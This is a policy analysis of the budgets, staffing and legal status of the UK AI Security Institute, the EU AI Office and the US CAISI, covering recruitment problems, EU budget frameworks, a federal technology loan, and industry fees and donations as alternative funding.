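*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. The committee praised the institute's work but warned that it had depended on companies' cooperation and on its ability to attract talented staff, and said the government should protect both. Ministers normally reply to such reports within two months, so an answer is due by mid-January 2027.

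In a BBC interview in December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British AI law because it might cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). His worry has some basis. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that it took 17 days to restore access. The institute's budget was unchanged during and after those 17 days.

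Reynolds's objection applies to a law that would put duties on companies. It is much weaker against a short act that only created the institute, listed its functions and gave its head a fixed term, since such an act would give developers no reason to withhold a model. Ministers have tended to treat the two as a single project, so the institute's legal status has been delayed by a harder argument about regulation.

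#### What a statute would add

ARIA is a useful comparison because Parliament gave it a founding act in 2022. The act prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years, so a government that disliked it would have to pass another law or cut its funding. Ministers still decide the size of its grant. ARIA's budget is due to more than double, but probably more because the agency is young and successive governments have liked it than because of its legal form.

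The UK Space Agency had no founding act, and the government merged it into DSIT in April 2026. Yet DSIT plans to raise spending on the agency's work from £668 million in 2025/26 to £720 million in 2029/30. The AI Security Institute could also lose its separate existence, but it faces the opposite risk too, because ministers could keep its name and director while cutting its funding.

A statute or arm's-length status would probably make the institute's finances easier to follow. A separate public body normally publishes annual accounts, and its chief executive answers to Parliament for its spending. MPs, who now have to ask the department, could then see for themselves whether the institute had received its £60 million.

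### A lost department and another £120 million

Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that drew up the four-year plan, soon after taking office and divided its work among other departments. In September, ministers admitted that they had still not reassigned some of that work, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

The institute appears to have come through this well. Narayan works from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and attends cabinet. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Being close to the prime minister helps the institute while he cares about AI, but it also leaves the institute more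 exposed to the next change of prime minister than it would be in an ordinary science department.

When a government splits a department, the Treasury moves the money to whichever departments take over the work. But DSIT's ministers had only planned how to divide its research budget, and their successors have no duty to follow that plan. The institute's £60 million a year therefore depended on those successors.

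On 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), John Healey announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The money was part of a package for his Budget four days later, along with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

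The Treasury did not say in its announcement how many years the £120 million would cover. If ministers spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year. In 2025/26 prices, the 2029/30 budget would then be worth about £92 million, a real increase of 40 per cent instead of the planned 16 per cent cut. If they also included the current financial year, the budget would be £90 million a year, and its 2029/30 value would be about £83 million in the same prices, an increase of 26 per cent. About £30 million would have been enough to restore the institute's original buying power for the three remaining full years.

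The timing matters as much as the amount. Ministers responded within a few months to that summer's incidents with AI agents. In the United States, the president requested $27 million for CAISI in April, and Congress had not decided by December. British ministers are free to abandon a settlement or improve one quickly, and so far the institute has gained more from that freedom than it has lost.

### What four years of planned money allow

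A planned budget helps most with commitments that last longer than a year. The institute now has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's speech, and it competes for them with companies that pay more. It can offer a researcher a three-year contract and be reasonably confident of funding the third year. CAISI's managers often can't be sure of even the current year's budget.

Research grants also benefit from multi-year funding. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the institute launched its Systemic Safety Grants, which support outside work on AI's risks to society, with £4 million for about 20 projects, out of £8.5 million set aside for the scheme. The AI Security Institute now puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. A university that hires a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher has to pay them for several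 years, so it will be reluctant to hire if the funder can promise only one. Computing suppliers also commonly charge less for capacity reserved for years than for capacity rented by the hour.

These commitments also protect the institute, because cancelling a signed contract may cost nearly as much as carrying on. A minister looking for quick savings will therefore find less to cut. Money the institute has not yet committed, such as salaries for vacant posts and the next round of grants, remains easy to cut.

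The protection weakens as the settlement nears its end. A three-year grant awarded in April 2027 would end in March 2030, when the settlement does. One awarded a year later would need money from a budget that nobody has set, so the institute can keep offering three-year grants only if the 2027 review extends the settlement.

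## The EU AI Office's posts, contracts and programme money

The EU AI Office has no budget line of its own. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The department pays the office's officials from the EU's administrative budget and its contract staff from Digital Europe, a spending programme for digital technology. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but no law sets a minimum number of enforcement staff. The two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people when that power took effect.

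### Who decides how many people work there

Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) sets out how the office would be funded. DG CONNECT had to find the officials among its existing staff. Money redirected from Digital Europe's administrative costs would pay for other employees, and the part of the programme reserved for AI would cover the office's operations. The office therefore started with only money and people that the EU had already assigned to something else.

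| Type of staff | How long they can stay | Who decides the number | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and temporary staff | Officials until retirement, temporary staff usually for a few years | Parliament and the Council set the Commission's total, and the Commission divides it among departments | The EU's administrative budget |
| Contract agents | Six years at most | The Commission, within the money that Parliament and the Council approve | Digital Europe |
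| National experts on loan | Usually up to four years | The Commission and the employer that lends them | The employer pays the salary and the Commission an allowance |

Parliament and the Council control permanent posts most tightly, through the establishment plan. The Commission's leadership divides these posts among its departments, and DG CONNECT's managers decide how many go to the AI Office and how many to telecoms or online platforms. Members of the European Parliament who want a bigger AI Office can vote for more posts, but the Commission could give them to other departments or teams.

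The seven-year financial framework also gives the Commission a reason to hire contract agents, because it caps administrative spending separately from programme spending. Governments that pay more into the EU budget than they get back have long wanted a small administration, and the Commission assumed when planning for 2021–2027 that its staff numbers would stay level. Hiring contract agents with Digital Europe money avoids an argument over the administrative ceiling but leaves slightly less money for AI projects.

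Holistic AI, a company that sells AI compliance software, wrote in early 2024 that member states had been reluctant to provide more resources and had agreed to use Digital Europe money instead. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the terms of Article 8.

The office's initial funding was €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article does not give the number of years the money had to last. It compares the sum with the £100 million for Britain's wider taskforce, which makes the European office look poorer than it was.

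### From 80 promised recruits to 140 staff

In December 2023, when negotiators agreed the AI Act, the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement it (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). A year later Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act, complained that the AI Office had only about 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on the act. The rest dealt with matters such as international coordination and socially useful applications of AI.

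Transformer reported that the office had more than 125 staff by about September 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In mid-2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply that the office had a little over 140. The Commission either hired fewer people than it had planned or lost some existing staff.

More detailed staffing figures appeared as the office's enforcement powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported on 28 July that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from the Cypriot newspaper Politis, gives a combined 71 staff for that unit and the one that handles regulation and compliance.

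| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | | |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | | More than 40 |
| Late July 2026 | | 71, in two units | 36 |
| End of 2027, if recruitment goes to plan | | About 111, in two units | |

The safety unit had roughly 40 people. A count taken a few weeks after Virkkunen gave her figure was lower. Some people may have left, or she may have included trainees and outside staff whom the later count omitted.

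According to the table, the office grew by about 55 people between December 2024 and mid-2026, and about 40 of them seem to have gone to the AI Act. Voss's complaint that the Commission was spreading new staff across unrelated work was much less justified by then. But two and a half years after the Commission promised 80 extra staff, the two units had only 71 people, including those who were there before.

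### The next recruits

Press reports and official documents give several figures for the staff still to come, but most of these figures refer to the same people. The figures stem from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendment gives the office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the leading chatbots. The office also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

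In the financial statement for the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), officials estimated that the extra work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff:

| | Moved from other work | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract agents and other external staff | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 15 | 38 | 53 |

MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described all 53 as additional hires, but the increase is probably 38. The Commission's own document gives that figure several times in its explanation of the staffing needs, although a footnote to the cost tables counts all 48 external staff as additional.

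None of the 38 would have a permanent post, and cost is one likely reason. For 2027, the statement budgets €4.858 million for the 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each, and €940,000 for the five officials, or €188,000 each. The Commission can therefore employ nearly two contract agents for the price of one official. These figures are average costs to the EU budget, and a recruit's salary would be lower.

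The money would again come from elsewhere in the Digital Europe programme. For 2026 the Commission planned to take €2.6 million from the programme's money for administrative costs, and for 2027 €6.3 million from the budget line that pays for AI projects.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission announced the expansion. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that an additional 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. But the team may not have been ready to start work. In the same month, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) invited applications, by 8 September, for about 40 contract jobs that the Commission expected to fill during 2027.

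The 38 and the 40 are almost certainly the same jobs. The numbers nearly match, both relate to enforcement, and the Commission had no other published plan for so many new staff. If so, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, rather than the nearly 150 you would get by adding the two announcements together.

It would also mean the recruits are late. The Commission had budgeted for the external staff to work for six months of 2026, so it must have expected them by July. A delay of at least half a year matters more for general-purpose models, which the office has had to police since August with its existing staff, than for high-risk AI systems, because the same amendment postponed the rules on those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

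### Why money does not fill the posts

The Commission has struggled to recruit even when it had the money. It first advertised for technology specialists in March 2024. Nine months later, the Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described those posts as still "undergoing recruitment". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

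The hiring procedure takes time. Candidates for contract agent posts register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and separately tell DG CONNECT that they are interested in the AI Office. If a vacancy fits a candidate's profile, the department may invite the candidate to sit a computer-based test and attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. The European Commission (2026) has also advertised for an administrative assistant whose tasks may include helping to recruit the rest of the enforcement staff.

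Senior posts took the longest to fill. In September 2025 the safety unit had no permanent head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Vacancies in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Transformer compares this with pay packages of more than a million dollars at leading AI companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

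A bigger budget would not change these salaries. The pay scales for EU staff are set in a regulation that only Parliament and the Council can amend, and the same scales apply to AI researchers, lawyers and economists. With more money, DG CONNECT could hire more people at the official rates, but it could not offer an exceptional researcher double the official salary. Britain's institute has been able to pay above normal civil service rates, and at least two people had left the AI Office for it by September 2025.

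The office also recruits from a smaller pool than the British institute. Its staff must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, while the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that many of Europe's AI experts move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Applicants and observers have also complained of pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, thought this reflected an implicit political wish rather than a formal rule. The Commission does track representation, since its *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers to a list of under-represented member states.

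The new recruits will get one-year contracts, which can be extended to a total of six years. Some EU offices and agencies can give contract agents permanent contracts, but the AI Office cannot because, despite its name, it is not a "European Office" under EU financial rules. The Commission hired 27 technology specialists through its first recruitment rounds of 2024. Those on six-year contracts will have to leave in about 2030 or 2031, when they will be the office's most experienced staff, unless they find another type of post.

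This is a real weakness, though a limit on tenure has some advantages in a field that changes so quickly. Specialists may be happy to spend three or four years in government and then return to industry or a university. But a case against a large developer could easily last longer than that, and a change of investigators partway through would help the company.

The office can attract good people, but it hires slowly and loses some of them. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND think tank, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández.

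### How many people the work needs

The best-known estimate comes from Pour Demain, a think tank active in Switzerland and Brussels. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that it recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter to the Commission in September 2026, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an article on a Czech website.

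Christoph gives Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff without the calculation behind it, but the request is moderate compared with other teams. Britain's institute had about 250 people in August 2025, some 90 of them in technical roles, although it has no law to enforce. The Commission promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 for its work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it pays for part of that work with a fee on the largest platforms. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units by the same date.

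How far the office is from 160 depends on which staff are counted. The safety unit alone has 36 people and would have to grow more than fourfold. Including the compliance unit brings the present total to 71. The planned recruits would raise that to about 111, and the Commission would need roughly 50 more in the following three years. Critics tend to cite the 36, while the Commission tends to cite the 140. The number of staff supervising general-purpose models is probably between 36 and 71, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the act.

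Raising the safety unit from 36 to 160 people would cost little. At the Commission's average of €101,000 for an external employee, the 124 extra people would cost about €12.5 million a year, or about €23 million if they were officials. By comparison, Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's owner, would exceed €9 billion.

#### The workload

The office's tasks include checking developers' documentation, evaluating their models and investigating complaints. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities even before the Omnibus, but the count is a poor measure of workload because it includes both one-off tasks, such as drafting a guideline, and weekly ones, such as supervising OpenAI. Better evidence comes from the Omnibus financial statement, in which Commission officials wrote that the office's staff were "fully allocated" to existing tasks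 and that it could therefore free only 15 people for the new ones.

The office's workload will also grow on a fixed timetable. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, so the office will then have a large group of older models to supervise. The rules for many high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. The Omnibus also gives the office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected breach the authority has referred. The office must meet that deadline even if it is short-staffed, though it can postpone investigations of its own.

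Parliament and the Council did cut some of the work that the estimate of 53 staff had covered. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported during the negotiations that governments wanted to restrict the office's new role. The final law leaves systems for critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts to national authorities, along with many of those that banks and insurers use. The Commission had proposed to exclude only AI in regulated products. Outside testing bodies must also carry out the pre-market checks that some high-risk systems require, whereas the proposal would have allowed the office to do them itself.

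The office can also do more than its headcount suggests. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, the EU's cybersecurity agency supports DG CONNECT, and Digital Europe money can pay for outside evaluations. Its workload is also limited because only a few companies in the world develop the most advanced models. Its existing staff were enough to begin making formal requests to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

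Sending a request takes less work than checking the answers, though, and much less than proving a breach. The office has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. This is a reasonable way to treat companies that cooperate, and other regulators do the same. It is also the cheapest way to supervise, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the office is being patient or has too few investigators. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints, with no systematic checks.

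The AI Office would need far more people for a contested fine. EU judges examine the Commission's evidence closely, and in 2022 they annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine on Intel because the economic analysis behind it was incomplete. A developer facing a large fine under the AI Act would have good reason to look for similar gaps, and could spend more on one case than the safety unit costs in a year.

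### A duty to provide "adequate resources"

The AI Act of 2024 required member states to give their national authorities adequate money, staff and technical means, but set no such requirement for the AI Office.

The Omnibus filled part of this gap. Under a new paragraph in Article 64 of the AI Act, the office must receive "adequate resources to effectively perform its duties and exercise its powers". The legislators added this clause, which was not in the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise, but does so in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force.

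Both passages begin with an exception. The duty applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so Parliament and the Council remain free to decide each year how much money and how many posts the Commission gets. Like an American authorisation, Article 64 provides no money. It is vaguer than H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, because it gives no figure.

The clause would be difficult to enforce in court. Parliament could in principle sue the Commission for neglecting the duty, but judges would have to decide what "adequate" means for a new kind of regulator. The Commission could also reply that it had worked within a budget that Parliament adopted. A developer under investigation would have little reason to complain that the office had too few staff to investigate it properly.

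The clause still has some political use. Members of Parliament can cite it when they question Virkkunen or negotiate the budget, and DG CONNECT can cite it when it competes with other departments for posts. In the recital on permanent staff, Parliament and the Council asked for permanent experts in July 2026, although the Commission's plan at the time provided no new permanent posts and the two institutions themselves decide how many such posts the Commission has.

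There are good reasons not to write a number into the law. Nobody in 2023 could have known how many investigators the AI Act would need in 2026, and a fixed figure might have become a maximum, as the $10 million for the American centre did. Those who set an annual budget can adjust it as the workload changes, if they want to. A legal minimum of, say, 100 enforcement staff would still have let them vary staffing above that level, but the legislators did not adopt one.

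The Commission has answered doubts about capacity mainly by pointing to the staff it has. In the mid-2026 reply to Parliament, Virkkunen cited the office's headcount and help from the cybersecurity agency. The Commission addressed governments' worries about cost in the Omnibus proposal, arguing that a central supervisor would save them money because national authorities would have fewer systems to oversee and would not each have to compete for the same few specialists. The argument is sound, but it depends on the Commission getting some of the resources that governments save.

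### The 2027 budget and the next framework

The planned recruitment depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its financial framework for 2028 to 2034. The EU had not decided either when the European Commission advertised the jobs. The Commission warned of this in the notice and reserved the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment".

The Commission estimated that the Omnibus tasks would cost €7.7 million in 2027. It intended to request the €6.3 million from the line for AI projects in that year's budget procedure. The other €1.4 million, already earmarked for the office, would pay mainly for the five officials and for operations. Nearly all of the money would be transferred within existing budgets, so governments had little financial reason to object. Supporters of AI projects might have one, because their programme would lose the €6.3 million.

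The next framework matters more, because a contract agent who starts a one-year contract in September 2027 will outlast both the present framework and Digital Europe, which end that December. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a framework worth almost €2 trillion for the following seven years, in which a new European Competitiveness Fund would absorb Digital Europe. The office's contract staff would then presumably depend on that fund's administrative budget and compete for it with everyone else who manages the fund. The Omnibus plan assumes another €7.3 million from Digital Europe's budget lines after 2027, although the programme will no longer exist in its present form.

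All 27 governments must agree on the framework, and Parliament must consent to it. If they are late, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending ceilings until a new framework is in place. That would maintain the administrative budget, which pays officials' salaries. It would not by itself extend Digital Europe, which has its own founding regulation. To keep paying contract agents with programme money, the EU would have to adopt the new fund or prolong the old programme.

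The AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the office needs more resources. By then the new framework should have been running for seven months. An evaluation that found the office too small could still lead to more posts in the 2029 or 2030 budget, but the Commission would have to fit them under ceilings that governments had agreed before seeing the findings.

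## Loans, fees and gifts as alternatives to annual appropriations

In 2024, CAISI received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund on top of the money Congress appropriated for it. Its managers could seek more from NIST's other laboratories, other government departments, charities or the AI industry, but US law restricts most of these options. Officials who receive money on the government's behalf must pay it into the Treasury unless a statute lets their agency keep it, so CAISI can't simply start charging developers for tests.

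IFP, a Washington think tank, has suggested most of the options in this table:

| Source | Who pays | Who approves it | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Modernization Fund | Taxpayers first, then NIST as it repays | The General Services Administration, OMB and a board of federal technology officials | An agreed technology project |
| NIST's flexible laboratory money | NIST's other research programmes | NIST, the Commerce Department and OMB | Any laboratory work |
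| Nonrecurring Expenses Fund | The Commerce Department, from expired balances | The department and OMB | Computer systems and buildings |
| Economy Act orders | Other federal agencies | Each customer agency | The work it orders |
| A NIST foundation, under the proposed EPIC Act | Companies and charities | Donors and the foundation | Mainly fellowships and partnerships |

### The $10 million loan

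The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, runs the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems and provided most of its money in a 2021 pandemic relief act. The AI Safety Institute was less than a year old in July 2024 and had no old systems to replace. GSA justified the loan in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) by saying that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI before using it. The money would pay for evaluation tools, model tests, guidance and research.

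GSA also said the investment aimed to save the government billions of dollars, but that can't have been a formal estimate. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), only 24 of the fund's 68 unclassified projects expected any savings as of June 2025, and their estimates totaled $1.06 billion.

NIST received the loan in two parts. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, which reproduces one of OMB's spending approvals, lists a transfer of $5.7 million, apparently in FY2024. NIST recorded another $4.3 million from GSA in FY2025. IFP counts the loan as $5 million a year for FY2025 and FY2026, and so estimates CAISI's annual budget at $15 million. By spring 2026 NIST had committed $6.2 million of the loan, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*.

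The repayment terms were lenient. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2024) allowed an agency to propose repaying 50 per cent, 75 per cent or all of what it received. Repayments had to start within a year of a transfer and normally finish within five years. NIST had made 20 per cent of its expected repayments by spring 2026, but the fund's project page doesn't give the total expected. NIST had paid $1 million and owed $4 million if it agreed to repay half, or had paid $2 million and owed $8 million if it agreed to repay everything. Equal instalments would cost it $1 million or $2 million a year until about 2029.

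The rules forbid an agency to plan on a budget increase to cover its repayments, so NIST must repay from its existing budget. It can use any account that supports information technology, and need not take the money from CAISI. If NIST did take it from CAISI, and CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million, the centre would have $8 million or $9 million a year, at least 40 per cent less than IFP's $15 million.

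Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the money at the time but told FedScoop, in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, that investing in AI safety required "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked appropriators for another $10 million for the institute but had not received it.

An agency that borrows from the fund depends on GSA and the fund's board for that money, rather than on annual appropriations. GSA releases the money in stages as a project meets its milestones, and the board, whose chair works in OMB, votes on each release. CAISI has received its full $10 million, so it no longer risks having a release withheld. Congress still controls the fund itself and took back $100 million from it in FY2024.

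A second loan would be harder to get. In May 2025 GSA began to favour projects that would repay in full. The fund's authority then lapsed in December 2025, which stopped new investments until Congress renewed it (Nextgov, *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September*, 2026). In August a draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the next deadline from 30 September to 11 December 2026, the day NIST's own stopgap expires. If the authority lapses again, GSA can still collect repayments but can't make new loans.

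### Money already inside the Commerce Department

NIST's leaders could give CAISI a larger share of the laboratory account without any loan. IFP estimates that roughly 70 per cent of the account is flexible. Close to that share was left after earmarks in FY2026, but more than half of what was left pays staff who already work on something else. IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year. The extra $74 million would take almost a fifth of what the laboratories have left after pay and benefits.

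This option leaves CAISI dependent on the same account and the same officials, and on OMB releasing the money. Congress appropriated NIST's FY2026 funds in January, but on 20 March OMB (2026) released laboratory money only through 10 April. A director who wanted to move $10 million to CAISI that month would have had to plan around three weeks of funding.

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund holds money that the department's agencies did not commit before it expired and that would otherwise go back to the Treasury. The US Code's *Department of Commerce Nonrecurring Expenses Fund* (2019) lets the department spend this money on modernising technology systems or improving buildings, if the work is necessary for the department's operation. OMB must approve, and the appropriations committees must receive 15 days' notice.

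IFP suggests using the fund for one-off investments or extra capacity at CAISI. One-off investments fit the statute better. Servers or a secure testing room would probably qualify, but a researcher's salary probably wouldn't. By IFP's method, computing would account for only about $6 million of the $84 million a year, and staff for most of the rest. The purpose could also be disputed, because CAISI's tests serve the whole government and the department could operate without them. But OMB accepted a generous definition of technology modernisation for the 2024 loan and might do so again.

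The fund had $112 million available in FY2026, after Congress moved $44 million from it to the weather agency. Most of its new money came from expired Census Bureau balances. OpenOMB's *Nonrecurring Expenses Fund* lists eight projects, none of them for CAISI, including $24 million for moving and upgrading a census processing centre and $16.5 million for a communications test site. Only $1.24 million had no project attached, so CAISI would have had to displace another project or wait for more money to expire.

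### Paid work for other agencies

The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another at cost. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could pay CAISI to test a model it wanted to use at the border. The buying agency must have money available and decide that a private company could not do the work as cheaply or conveniently. That last condition could be hard to meet now that private organisations also evaluate AI models, though few can work with classified information.

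Orders from several agencies would make CAISI less dependent on any one of them and show appropriators that other departments valued its work. But those agencies get their money from appropriations too, often for a single year, so a stopgap budget or shutdown would affect them at the same time as CAISI. The agencies would also decide what CAISI tested. If it relied on orders, it might have little time for research that no department needed yet, or for publishing an assessment that a customer would rather keep private.

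IFP treats such orders as a stopgap that would not support even a small version of CAISI. It says the same of borrowing staff from other agencies, or from universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow outside specialists temporarily. Borrowed staff would help with the shortage of experts, but their employers could call them back.

### Gifts from companies and charities

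The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a non-profit foundation to raise private money for NIST. Members introduced it in the last Congress and again in this one. According to IFP, the foundation could pay for talent fellowships and industry partnerships that NIST is poorly placed to run directly. Appropriations would still have to pay for CAISI's core work.

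A foundation would take donations on the agency's behalf, but that doesn't always keep donors and officials apart. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, has had a similar foundation since the 1990s. Alcohol companies used it to pledge most of the money for a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. NIH stopped the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that NIH officials had courted the companies and that the design seemed likely to favour alcohol. AI developers would be among the obvious donors to a NIST foundation, and fellowships they paid for could raise similar doubts about the people who evaluate their models.

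Britain's AI Security Institute already works with private donors. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to fund outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The project began with £15 million and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. Its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The partners provide part of their support as computing credits instead of cash.

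OpenAI's gift is nearly as large as the £6 million cut in the institute's own annual budget, but it can't replace that money because it goes to the Alignment Project, which pays universities and other outside researchers. The institute's own staff test the models, so if every company withdrew its funding, some research would stop but the tests would continue. Keeping donations separate from testing is a sensible way to limit a donor's influence, although the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, which also give it voluntary access to their models.

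### Fees on the companies that a regulator supervises

A compulsory fee doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The EU charges the largest online platforms one under the Digital Services Act. The Commission supervises services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their owners cover the cost. Officials first estimate the cost of supervision for the coming year. They then divide it among the services according to average monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) describes, and apply a cap based on each owner's profit. Roughly:

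fee = the smaller of (total cost × share of users) and (0.05% × worldwide net income)

Suppose supervision costs €50 million and a company has 10 per cent of the users, so its share is €5 million. If it made a profit of €4 billion the year before, the cap of 0.05 per cent of net income reduces its fee to €2 million, and the other companies have to cover the missing €3 million. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) gave this percentage as the fee, but it is the maximum.

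The Commission charged about €45 million in the first round and about €58 million in the second. EU law reserves this income for supervision, so supervision does not compete with other programmes for it in the annual budget. The second round's fees would come to €290,000 for each of the 200 staff the Commission promised for this work, enough to pay for outside studies and computer systems as well as salaries.

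#### The 2025 court judgments

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and the EU's General Court annulled them on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and the parallel Meta case, the court ruled against the Commission for setting its method for counting users in the decisions that fixed each company's fee, but it did not overturn the principle of a fee. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*, the judges called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee and said it belonged in a delegated act, a type of Commission regulation that Parliament or the Council can block.

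The Court left the fees in force for up to 12 months, so the Commission didn't lose the money immediately. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* quoted a spokesperson who called the remedy a "purely formal correction". The Commission could comply fairly simply, since the Court suggested that it add the counting method to its existing regulation on fees, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

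The Commission appealed Meta's and TikTok's wins over the supervisory fee, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). It also set new fees in November 2025, and TikTok sued to annul them in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees*. A fee frees a regulator from annual budget negotiations, but the companies that pay it can challenge it in court each year.

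#### A fee for the EU AI Office

No EU institution appears to have formally proposed a similar annual fee for supervising general-purpose AI models. The AI Act does not include one, and the Commission plans to fund new AI Office staff from existing programmes. The Digital Omnibus proposal came closest, since it would have let the Commission charge developers of certain high-risk systems for pre-market checks. The final law left those checks to outside testing bodies.

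The fees would be small for the largest developers. At the Commission's average cost for contract staff, the 160 people that think tanks want by 2030 would cost about €16 million a year. Alphabet made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so the Digital Services Act formula would cap its fee alone at about $50 million. The same formula would raise nothing from unprofitable rivals such as OpenAI, which has lost billions of dollars a year, because the cap is based on profit. Amazon owed no fee for its online shop in the first round because it made a loss in 2022, and Meta has complained that profitable companies pay for the others.

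Basing the cap on turnover would allow the fee to cover companies that make no profit. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, is introducing a fee for companies with relevant worldwide revenue above £250 million, whether or not they are profitable. A fee to fund Britain's AI Security Institute would need an act of Parliament, and ministers have been unwilling to legislate on AI developers at all.

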